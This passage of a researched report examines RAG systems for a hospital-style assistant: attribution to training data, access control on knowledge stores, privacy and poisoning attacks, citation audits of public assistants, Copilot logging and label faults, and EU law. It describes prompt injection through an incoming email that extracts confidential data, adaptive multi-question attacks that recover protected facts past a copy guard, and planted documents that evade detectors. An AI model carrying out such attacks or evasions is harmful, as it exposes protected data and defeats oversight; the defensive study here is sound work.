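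An earlier answer can influence a later one, which matters when people edit the store. If a pharmacist corrected GEN-07 while a nurse was mid-conversation, the assistant might repeat the dose it had already given, so starting a new conversation would be safer.

Smaller open models more often answer from their weights instead of the supplied text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 such models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models answered from their weights 24% of the time. The figure was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for companies' founders, partly because many of the smaller models had never learned who the founders were. Among the 31, larger models answered from their weights more often. A passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false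 claim made every model more likely to repeat it.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change how often the model relied on its weights by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between weights and context is not a stable property of a model. A hospital would have to test its own prompt template and retest it after changing the wording.

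### Tracing an answer to the training data

Answers from a language model's weights can sometimes be attributed to sources if the training data are public, although advocates of knowledge stores often claim otherwise. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu. They searched its 97 million documents for answers to two standard question sets, Natural Questions and the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. They had another model discard coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions the right date in an unrelated context. They found supporting documents for 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items.

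Without help, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered only about 1% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about 20% of the supported Natural Questions items. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as for those that appeared in at most five. The accuracy of these models therefore depends heavily on documents that anyone can look up.

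The study is also relevant to RAG. When Gu and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the 2.2-billion-parameter models gave the exact answer to about 72% of the supported SQuAD questions and 61% of the unsupported ones. The weights seem to have helped even when the model had the right passage, although the supported questions may also have been easier.

For larger models, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with all of OLMo's training data. It finds word-for-word matches among 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can click on the phrase and see training documents that contain it. The developers warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer.

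Exact matching also fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each changed name broke up the match.

Influence functions try to estimate cause directly. They approximate how much a model's answer would change if its developers removed one training document and trained it again:

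influence(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) is the direction in which training on document *z* moves the weights, *g*(*q*) is the corresponding direction for the answer in question, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. A document scores highly if learning from it also makes the answer more likely. *H* is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

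*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested these approximations by retraining. The researchers removed every sentence that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, trained small models with and without those sentences, and checked whether the high-scoring documents were responsible for the difference between the models. On average the high-scoring documents were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. In earlier work that the paper summarises, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

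*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search finds supporting documents better than influence methods in some comparisons and worse in others. It also finds that repeated facts and distracting documents make attribution less accurate. Both are common in web-scale training data.

With open training data, an auditor can often find documents that state a fact, and can show that models rarely answer correctly about facts missing from the data. But nobody can yet reliably identify which documents produced a particular answer, and if the developer keeps the training data private, an outsider can't search it. With RAG, it is also uncertain which passages produced an answer, but an auditor can test every combination of five retrieved passages with 31 extra runs of the model. Testing one training document in the same way would require retraining the model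 without it.

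## Security tests: restricting and reviewing the store

A retrieval log helps the hospital after something has gone wrong. To keep the gentamicin dose from the visitor, the hospital's software has to control which entries the model may read for each question.

### An early test without permissions

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported one of the first security tests of a knowledge store in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. They studied kNN-LMs, in which stored tokens help determine the next word. Their private data was about 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. They put the emails in the store, trained the model on them, or did both. Then they acted as outsiders who could only send text to the system, and counted how many phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses they could extract and how many longer texts they could largely reconstruct.

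| Where the emails were | Perplexity on other Enron emails | Identifiers extracted | Texts reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 30.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights only | 20.6 | 28 | 620 |
| Store only | 18.4 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.1 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that private data leaks more readily from a store than from a model's weights. Slightly more identifiers did leak from the store (35, against 28 from the weights), but the results for reconstructed texts slightly favor the opposite conclusion. Moving private text from the weights to an unrestricted store clearly did not protect it.

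The researchers also replaced the identifiers with harmless text. When the network that processed the prompts had also trained on cleaned emails, extraction fell to zero, or in one case to a single phone number. When it had trained on the original emails, 16 to 23 identifiers could still be extracted, presumably from its weights. Cleaning reduced accuracy only slightly, but it works only for information that software can recognise, such as phone numbers. It also removes the information for everyone, whereas the hospital wants the nurse to keep seeing the dose.

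### Permissions attached to entries

Designers usually give different people different views of a store by attaching an access control list to each entry, naming the people or groups who may read it. Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs instead of individuals, so GEN-07 might be open to "clinical staff". Attribute-based access control can use any property of the person, the entry or the situation, such as the ward or the time of day.

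*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that grants access based on both a role and a relationship. A hospital could use it to open a patient's record only to a doctor (the role) who is treating that patient (the relationship). The gate sits between the assistant and the store and applies a policy written by an accountable authority. It never reads the text of the request, so a user can't change its decision by rewording the request.

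Some questions require permissions set at a finer level than the whole document. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks for assistants that query databases: whether the user may access the person or thing in the question, the area of data, and the individual fields. A user may also be allowed an answer to only part of a question. For example, a hospital visitor could be told what gentamicin treats but not what dose a particular patient received. The paper recommends checking permissions before showing the user any possible matches. If the assistant asked "Which John Smith do you mean?" and listed three patients, it would reveal that they were in the hospital.

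The permissions usually already exist in the system where people keep their documents. Microsoft (2026) describes copying permissions out of SharePoint, its document-sharing system, because search indexes and the software that feeds language models can't interpret them. A common shortcut is to let the assistant read every site in the organisation, which discards the permissions. Copied permissions can also go out of date. If the hospital withdrew a nurse's access at noon but updated the index at midnight, the assistant would apply the old permission for twelve hours. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about relying on the saved result of an earlier permission check.

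*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that a language model can help people write and review access policies but should not be asked to enforce permissions described in its prompt. The paper recommends leaving access decisions to separate software that always gives the same result for the same request.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well models enforce access permissions. They took two collections of questions about databases, defined four roles that could see different tables and columns, and asked four models to answer permitted questions and refuse the rest. They scored refusals by F1, which is 1 if a model refuses exactly the requests it should. With prompting alone, scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. The best system used one model call to write the database query and another to check it against the policy, but it still let through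 13% of the forbidden requests. All the systems became less reliable as policies grew longer, which does not happen with an ordinary permission check. The models were fairly small ones from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

### Before or after the search

Suppose the visitor asks about gentamicin and the hospital's software retrieves the five closest entries. It can apply the visitor's permissions at three points:

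- **Before the search.** The software ranks only entries that the visitor may read.
- **After the search.** The software ranks everything, takes the top five and removes the forbidden ones before the model reads them.
- **After the answer.** The model reads all five entries, and a filter inspects what it has written.

The last option is the weakest. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, points out that ordinary permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the text. Filtering after the search avoids that problem but can lose useful entries. If the five closest entries are all for clinical staff, the filter removes them and the visitor gets nothing, even if LEAF-31 was sixth.

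Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 defence papers and conclude that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) for the finding that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. They do not say whether the context was exposed to the language model or only to the search software, and the figure means something very different in each case.

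Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, generated 10,000 histories in which an assistant talks with different groups of people and remembers what they tell it. The assistant must later answer a question without using anything that the people now present are not entitled to know. Liu examined the exact text that each method would give the model.

| Method | Model inputs containing a forbidden item | Relevant permitted facts in the top five |
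| --- | --- | --- |
| No permission check | 82% | 67% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74% |
| Filter after the search | 0% | 97% |
| Check before ranking | 0% | 97% |

Filtering after the search let nothing through because the filter ran before the model read anything. It also lost nothing, since the search fetched 20 items and at most eight were deliberate distractions about other people. The 86.1% therefore probably does not count text that reached the language model past a working filter. Sibo Liu summarises Namboothiri as arguing that permission checks must come before any learned component, which could include a model that only re-ranks search results. On that reading, 86.1% is the share of queries in which restricted text passed through software that did not need it. This is still a risk if the software keeps its own logs or runs on another company's servers, but it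 does not mean that 86.1% of answers leak restricted text.

Checking permissions also improved the search. Without a check, facts about other people pushed facts that the assistant was allowed to use out of the top five.

The forbidden items rarely appeared in the answers. AI judges found that only 7 of the unchecked system's 9,984 answers gave a fact about the wrong person. An auditor who looked only for such mistakes would have missed nearly all of the exposure, which a log of the entries given to the model would have revealed. The 82% figure depends on how Liu built the histories, which contained many similar facts about different people, so it does not estimate how often such exposure occurs in real assistants.

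Even when the system checks access first, hidden entries could still slightly change the order of the entries a user can see, because the search in this experiment ranked entries partly by how rare their words were across the whole store. Removing this effect would require separate word statistics for each group of readers.

### Putting the rule in the database

A programmer can forget to call a permission check, wherever it happens. Row-level security is a database feature that avoids this by attaching the permission rule to the table. The database then adds the rule to every query, whichever program sends it.

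Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two ways of serving 20 tenants (separate teams or customers sharing one system) from a store of 50,000 documents. One design searched the vectors first and then filtered by tenant in application code, while the other did both in a single database query. Over 1,000 queries, the application-code design leaked another tenant's documents 0.2% of the time, and the single-query design never did.

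These figures are weaker evidence than they look. In the simulated test, the researchers modelled the bugs that caused the leaks, so the 0.2% reflects their assumptions about how often programmers make such mistakes. It also amounts to only two leaks, and the difference between two and zero could easily be chance. Even with no leaks in 1,000 queries, the true leakage rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Budigi and Sirigiri write that large companies' systems receive tens of thousands of queries a second, and at 10,000 a second, a 0.2% rate would mean 20 leaks a second.

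The better argument for row-level security is that an administrator writes the rule once and the database then applies it automatically. The paper doesn't quite follow this design, because the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print lists the tenant and the permitted users among its search conditions, which a programmer could leave out. Row-level security also has to be set up properly. PostgreSQL, the database in the test, exempts a table's owner from the rule by default, so an assistant that connected with the owner's account could read every row. An intruder who copies the storage files also avoids the rule, as in the soft-deletion experiments.

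### Wrong and missing labels

A permission check depends on document labels, which can be missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on their own collection of 192 documents with four small open models. When the labels were correct, no forbidden document reached a model. They then removed 12.5% of the labels in one run and made some labels wrong in another.

| Labels | Forbidden documents reaching the model | Forbidden documents copied word for word |
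| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 0% | 0% |
| Some missing, unlabelled documents open to all | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% |
| Some missing, unlabelled documents hidden | 0% | 0% |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% |

Hiding unlabelled documents lowered answer scores only slightly. On ordinary questions, the models' scores for overlap with the right answer ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 with complete labels, and from 0.23 to 0.35 with unlabelled documents hidden. The hospital should therefore hide any document without a label. This doesn't protect against wrong labels, because the software can't detect them. Wrong labels are also easy to create in bulk. SharePoint documents can inherit permissions from their folder, so someone who saves the antibiotic protocol to a public folder may make the whole protocol public.

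Software that infers permissions from the content of a question or document does not yet control access reliably. In the surveyed papers, one AI filter for user roles reached an F1 of 0.89 on 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidential company projects, caught only 74% of the cases it should have when users didn't name the project.

### Answers that several people will read

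Suppose a patient's daughter emails the nurse to ask about treatment, and the nurse asks the assistant to draft a reply. The nurse is allowed to read GEN-07, so an ordinary check on the nurse's account lets the entry through, and the daughter learns the dose from the reply.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, argue that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved. If *V* is the set of people who will see the answer and *A*(*e*) is the set who may read entry *e*, the system can use the entry only when

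*V* ⊆ *A*(*e*),

which means that every person in *V* is also in *A*(*e*). The daughter is in *V* but not in *A*(GEN-07), so the model doesn't get the entry. If the nurse is going to review the draft, the system can instead ask for explicit consent to include it. For a shared document, *V* contains everyone who can open the document, including people who are not editing it at the time.

Bhatt and colleagues are worried about attackers as well as accidents. An incoming email becomes part of the assistant's input, so its sender can influence what the assistant looks up. In one case they describe, an outsider obtains a confidential figure from someone's mailbox, even though the mailbox's owner reads and approves the reply. Filters that look for suspicious messages or answers catch only some of these attacks. The participant rule keeps the confidential entry from reaching the model, so the attack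 fails however well the sender disguises it.

The rule becomes more restrictive with each added participant. A reply to someone outside the hospital could draw only on public entries. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to a model that a company has trained further on its own documents, so an employee may use the model only if they are allowed to read all of those documents. Microsoft sells a product based on this approach, Copilot Tuning. Training on more documents gives the model more knowledge but allows fewer people to use it.

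Sibo Liu extends the rule to summaries and other entries that an assistant writes for itself. If one entry is open to the pharmacist and the nurse, and another to the pharmacist and the doctor, a summary that combines them is open only to the pharmacist, who may read both. If the assistant can't identify someone in a conversation, it uses only public entries. But if it mistakes the daughter for a doctor, it will disclose the dose even though it applies the rule correctly.

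### Facts deduced from permitted entries

A visitor can sometimes work out a restricted fact from entries that are open to everyone. Suppose a public stock list gives the size of a gentamicin vial as 80 mg, and a public training slide lists four vials a day for a 64 kg adult. Neither entry states the daily dose per kg, but it is 4 × 80 / 64 = 5 mg. The visitor could ask the assistant to do the arithmetic, and both entries would pass every check described so far. Sibo Liu's rule for summaries doesn't help either, because under it a conclusion drawn from two public entries would also be public.

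Klisura and colleagues point out that permissions in a system that generates text have to limit what it can infer as well as what it can return. A language model makes this harder because its weights can supply one of the premises. If the model had learned the vial size in training, it could infer the rest from the slide alone, and the log would contain a single harmless-looking entry.

The hospital could forbid particular combinations of entries, but someone would have to identify them first. A store of 2.2 billion entries has about 2.4 billion billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. A more practical approach is to list the protected facts and, from a visitor's account, run the same tests for each one that the hospital would run after a deletion. This tests the store, weights and permissions together, but only for the listed facts. Researchers have paid this problem little attention.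 Liu and colleagues sort the 118 papers into seven groups, none of which is about deduction from permitted entries.

### Copying, facts and persistent attackers

Some users, such as subscribers to a licensed database, are allowed to ask questions about a document but not to copy it. The system can't withhold the entry from them, so developers often add a guard that stops answers from reproducing long passages of the source.

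Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removes any eight-word match with a protected document, even if the model has changed the punctuation or layout. For each document, people had written three questions about facts in it, which the researchers kept hidden from the attacker. The attacker was a program that could ask three questions and adapt each one to the previous answer. In the main test, on 40 documents and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, the results were:

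| Measure | No guard | Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents with a 20-token passage visibly copied | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden facts recovered | 60.0% | 48.3% |

The guard stopped the copying, as intended, but most of the facts still came out in other words. The 48.3% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 40 documents, with a reported range of about 37% to 61%. Adding the permission filter, which withheld some of the documents entirely, reduced recovery to 22.5%.

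With the guard on, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question, 5.0% after two, and 48.3% after three. A developer who tested the guard only with single questions would have concluded that it kept the facts secret.

Most published tests are of that kind. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 51 allow the attacker one query and 25 allow none, while only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the answers. Only 16 consider a legitimate user who tries to get more than they should. Developers nearly always test their own defences, and 72 papers raise serious concerns because they give little or no indication of how uncertain their results are. Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) report that their defence improves protection, nine report mixed results and one reports that its defence reduced it. Because the tests are so easy, this high success rate is weak evidence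 of how the defences would fare against a determined attacker.

The papers also measure different things. Only 21 of the 118 mainly measure whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed by an attacker. Of those, 14 mainly measure what appears in the system's answers, and adaptive attackers recovered protected information in about five of the 14. They did so in one of the 26 papers on access control. This fits the view that withholding an entry is safer than filtering an answer, but papers on access control often count only refusals or blocked documents, so they may miss information that leaks by other routes.

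Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems and likewise found a gap between proposed and mature protections. They found that data can leak from several places, including the stored documents, the retrieved passages and users' prompts. Protecting one may not protect the others. Encrypting the stored vectors, for example, doesn't stop the model from quoting the passages it receives.

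### Reviewing billions of entries

Permissions control who can read an entry, but someone still has to check whether it is true. A person who checked one entry every second, day and night, would need about 70 years to get through the 2.2 billion entries in Feldman and colleagues' larger store. A team of 100 people working eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would need a little over three years. Some entries, such as a drug dose, would take longer than a second to check. Budigi and Sirigiri put company stores at hundreds of millions to billions of documents, many of which would be longer than a single fact.

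The store also changes while people review it. If one entry in a thousand changed each day, checking the changed entries alone, at the same one second each, would take about 120 reviewers working those hours.

Reviewing a random sample takes less effort and works well for common errors. If reviewers checked 10,000 random entries and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all entries were wrong, though that could still be 660,000 of the 2.2 billion. Sampling is almost useless against deliberate attacks, because an attacker may need only a few entries on one subject. If an attacker planted five false entries, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 44,000 chance of including any of them.

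Automated screening can check every document. Liu and colleagues describe defences at three stages. Some screen new documents for signs of manipulation, such as unnatural wording or a vector suspiciously close to many different questions. Others look for odd passages among the search results. A third group has the model combine answers from several passages, so that one planted passage can't decide the result. Some of these have a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the attacker planted no more than a certain number of passages.

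Screening can work very well against attackers who don't try to evade it. One guardrail in the survey caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless items. At that false alarm rate, a screen for a 2.2-billion-entry store would flag about 33 million harmless entries, and a person checking one per second without a break would need more than a year to review them. When attackers had inside knowledge of the system and adapted to the defence, some detectors missed up to about 96% of planted documents.

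Most of these methods check for signs of manipulation rather than for false content. If a pharmacist typed 50 mg per kg instead of 5, GEN-07 would still have normal wording and an ordinary vector. Comparing it with other entries would expose the mistake only if the store held another statement of the dose. Combining several passages also can't correct a false entry when no other entry covers its subject.

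The hospital can reduce the problem by controlling who adds entries. Role-based permissions cover writing as well as reading, so the hospital could require a second pharmacist to approve any change to a dose. It could also use the retrieval log to decide what to review, starting with entries that the assistant reads often or that concern dangerous drugs. When a nurse reports a wrong dose, the hospital can use the log to list every other conversation in which the assistant retrieved that entry.

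## Deployed systems: what source records reveal and where logs fail

A hospital that runs its own assistant can read the retrieval log, but people outside OpenAI or Google usually can't read those companies' logs. These companies' public assistants often search the web before answering, so the web serves as their knowledge store. An outside auditor sees the answer and whatever sources the company displays with it.

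### Sources that readers can check

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examines how four assistants answered questions about the news. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, across 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers.

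The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers they checked from four AI assistants. In some, the cited page did not support the claim. Others gave no source, or made a statement about their sources that was wrong or impossible to check. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In one answer to the American broadcaster NPR, Gemini said it had used NPR sources but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. The EBU and BBC suggest that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting may have prompted such claims, so Gemini might do better on ordinary questions.

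The journalists could establish that the NPR claim could not be checked, but not why Gemini made it. Gemini may have read NPR's pages and linked to others, or it may never have retrieved NPR's pages. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. The search may have missed the articles, or the model may have ignored them. Google and Perplexity could find out from a retrieval log whether the pages were retrieved. A failure to retrieve them would need a different repair from a failure to use or cite them.

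A long list of sources can also mislead. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A reader can't tell whether the model read those six pages or the software merely attached them.

### Pages read and pages cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, used data that was closer to a log. The data came from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and covered 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 by 11 search-enabled models from three companies. Most answers came with a list of the pages the system had visited. The researchers defined the attribution gap as the number of pages visited minus the number cited.

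| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited, according to the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed GPT-4o's logs to little more than the pages the model went on to cite, which would explain why it appears to cite everything it reads. As evidence, they point out that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log. If they are right, the company that disclosed least had the smallest attribution gap, and ranking companies by that gap would reward incomplete logs.

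An empty log is just as hard to interpret. A third of Gemini's answers had no logged search, either because the model relied on its weights or because Google left the search out of the log. In the first case, correcting or blocking a web page would not have changed the answer.

The 92% figure for Gemini comes from LMArena data collected through Google's developer API, so it doesn't describe what users of the app saw. The EBU and BBC study, which used the consumer app, found direct links in more than half of Gemini's answers. Such measurements also go out of date quickly. *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit published in May 2026, found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 different sources per answer, far more than GPT-4o's median of two, though the questions were different.

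Links can be missing from an answer even when the model has searched the web. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to work out which sources Claude was using.

Strauss and colleagues want developers to provide a standard record with every answer. Each page would have a fixed identifier, which the software would log when it found, ranked and cited the page. Free tools such as OpenTelemetry can already do this. Outsiders could then compare companies on the same terms, but they would still have to trust each company to record every page.

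### What citations reveal about the sources

Even incomplete citations show which sites an assistant relies on. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) counted 131,514 citations and found that 18% of the sites accounted for 80% of them. Someone reviewing the quality of an assistant's sources could therefore start with those sites. According to the paper, displayed citations can't establish everything a system retrieved.

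*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) matched citations from seven AI systems with ownership and traffic records for thousands of news sites. In the typical country, all seven systems' citations were concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits were. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

Carragher also looked for citations of state-controlled media. With English questions, no system cited these outlets significantly more than their traffic would predict. In a second dataset that included other languages, when people asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when the questions were in English. Russian questions produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English questions did, and Mandarin questions produced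 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media.

Russia and China account for most of this effect. When Carragher weighted ten countries equally, state-controlled media in the typical country received 2.7 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, but the margin of error ran from 0.14 to 9.87. The data therefore can't show whether the pattern extends beyond a few countries.

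An earlier audit found that the language of a question made little difference to how often chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or other sites linked to the Russian state. None of the questions were in Russian, so the result doesn't conflict with Carragher's finding about questions in that language. The wording of the question mattered more, with such citations appearing in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence to support a pro-Russian claim.

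An assistant can cite state media to correct their claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The testers based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked those stories. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the test had 30 questions, and the six chatbots did better than four search engines.

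GDI's results were much worse, probably because it chose claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. One was that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Each model gave 128 answers about such contested or false claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated the claim. When Mistral repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude.

GDI then tested a form of access control by barring 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers in which those sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Agreement may have changed little because other sites carried the same claims. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article by the Russian state broadcaster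 RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. A list of banned sites would miss such copies, much as deleting one entry from an LMLM's database misses another entry with the same fact.

Readers may also not recognise a cited site. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard checked 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had political backers. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in this problem. Still, an operator could store each site's owner alongside its text and have the assistant name the owner in the citation.

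### A gap in the log and a label that failed

Companies that buy an assistant for their own documents usually get a log of its use. Microsoft records interactions with Copilot automatically if the customer has turned on auditing.

Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could return a file's contents without creating a complete audit entry. Security researcher Zack Korman reported the flaw that July. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August, but reportedly chose not to notify customers or assign it a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Tony Redmond confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the audit records now listed the SharePoint files Copilot had used to write its answers.

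The repair left the earlier records incomplete. An investigator looking into a leak from June 2025 can't treat a missing entry as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read the file. A customer who never heard about the flaw would have no reason to doubt the log.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat used confidential emails that it should have excluded, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's customers can label emails and files as confidential and set a rule to stop Copilot from processing them. The rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, although other folders seemed unaffected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue", and it was distributing a fix by 10 February.

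The folders were in users' own mailboxes, so the fault did not necessarily show anyone another person's mail. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including replies from other people. Customers had set the rule to keep confidential text away from the AI, regardless of which user was asking.

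In the experiments on document labels, restricted text reached the model when labels were missing or wrong, but here the software ignored correct labels. Office365ITPros was surprised that Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential messages.

The same article shows the rule working. The writer labelled a message about an invented "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about it. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. That was harmless for someone asking about their own email, but the same reply to a hospital visitor asking about a patient would confirm that the hospital had a record of that patient.

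### What the law asks for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It does not generally require a list of every passage retrieved. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so many RAG assistants will fall outside the rule.

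It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The hospital's retrieval log is similar, but it records searches made with questions instead of faces.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028.

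Data protection law already applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have wrong personal data corrected and, in many circumstances, to have their data erased. In October 2025, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) published *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), which gives guidance on how RAG affects the duties these rights create.

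DSK accepts much of the argument for a knowledge store. An organisation can easily update or delete personal data in the store, or disclose it to the person concerned, which it can't do with information in a model's weights. The organisation has to check regularly that its documents are accurate, current and complete, and should remove or anonymise personal data the assistant doesn't need.

The guidance assumes an ideal case in which every fact in an answer comes from the documents and the model supplies only the language. DSK acknowledges in a footnote that systems do not always achieve this and that the organisation may need extra safeguards. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, using it in a RAG system does not correct that.

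Two regional authorities are similarly cautious. ULD's *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from the authority in Schleswig-Holstein, notes that RAG does not reduce the information in the model and that its workings remain only partly transparent. It also warns that a system could link data from the store with data from the weights, the same problem as when a visitor deduces a dose from two harmless facts. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from the Bavarian authority BayLfD, is more confident about separating users. It says that strict separation between clients, with the right configuration, removes the fear that internal information will reach other users of the same model. However, the Copilot label failure shows that software can fail to apply a rule that the customer has configured correctly.

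Logging and erasure can conflict. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. But a retrieval log that contains the text of a patient's record is also personal data. The GDPR exempts data that an organisation must keep by law from the right to erasure. A hospital with a high-risk system might therefore have to delete a patient's entry from the store at once but keep some trace of its use in the log. Logging only entry numbers would reduce the conflict.

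### How often do these failures happen?

The percentages from outside audits depend on the auditors' questions, which may be very different from what people normally ask. Maristany de las Casas used equal numbers of neutral, slanted and malicious questions. If 90% of real questions on those topics were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the overall rate would fall from about 18% to 12%. That estimate is uncertain because the rate for neutral questions comes from only 100 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the true rate for neutral questions could plausibly be between 6% and 19%.

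Asking each question only once adds another uncertainty, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, some answers stated it as fact, others attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and at least one said there was no evidence for it.

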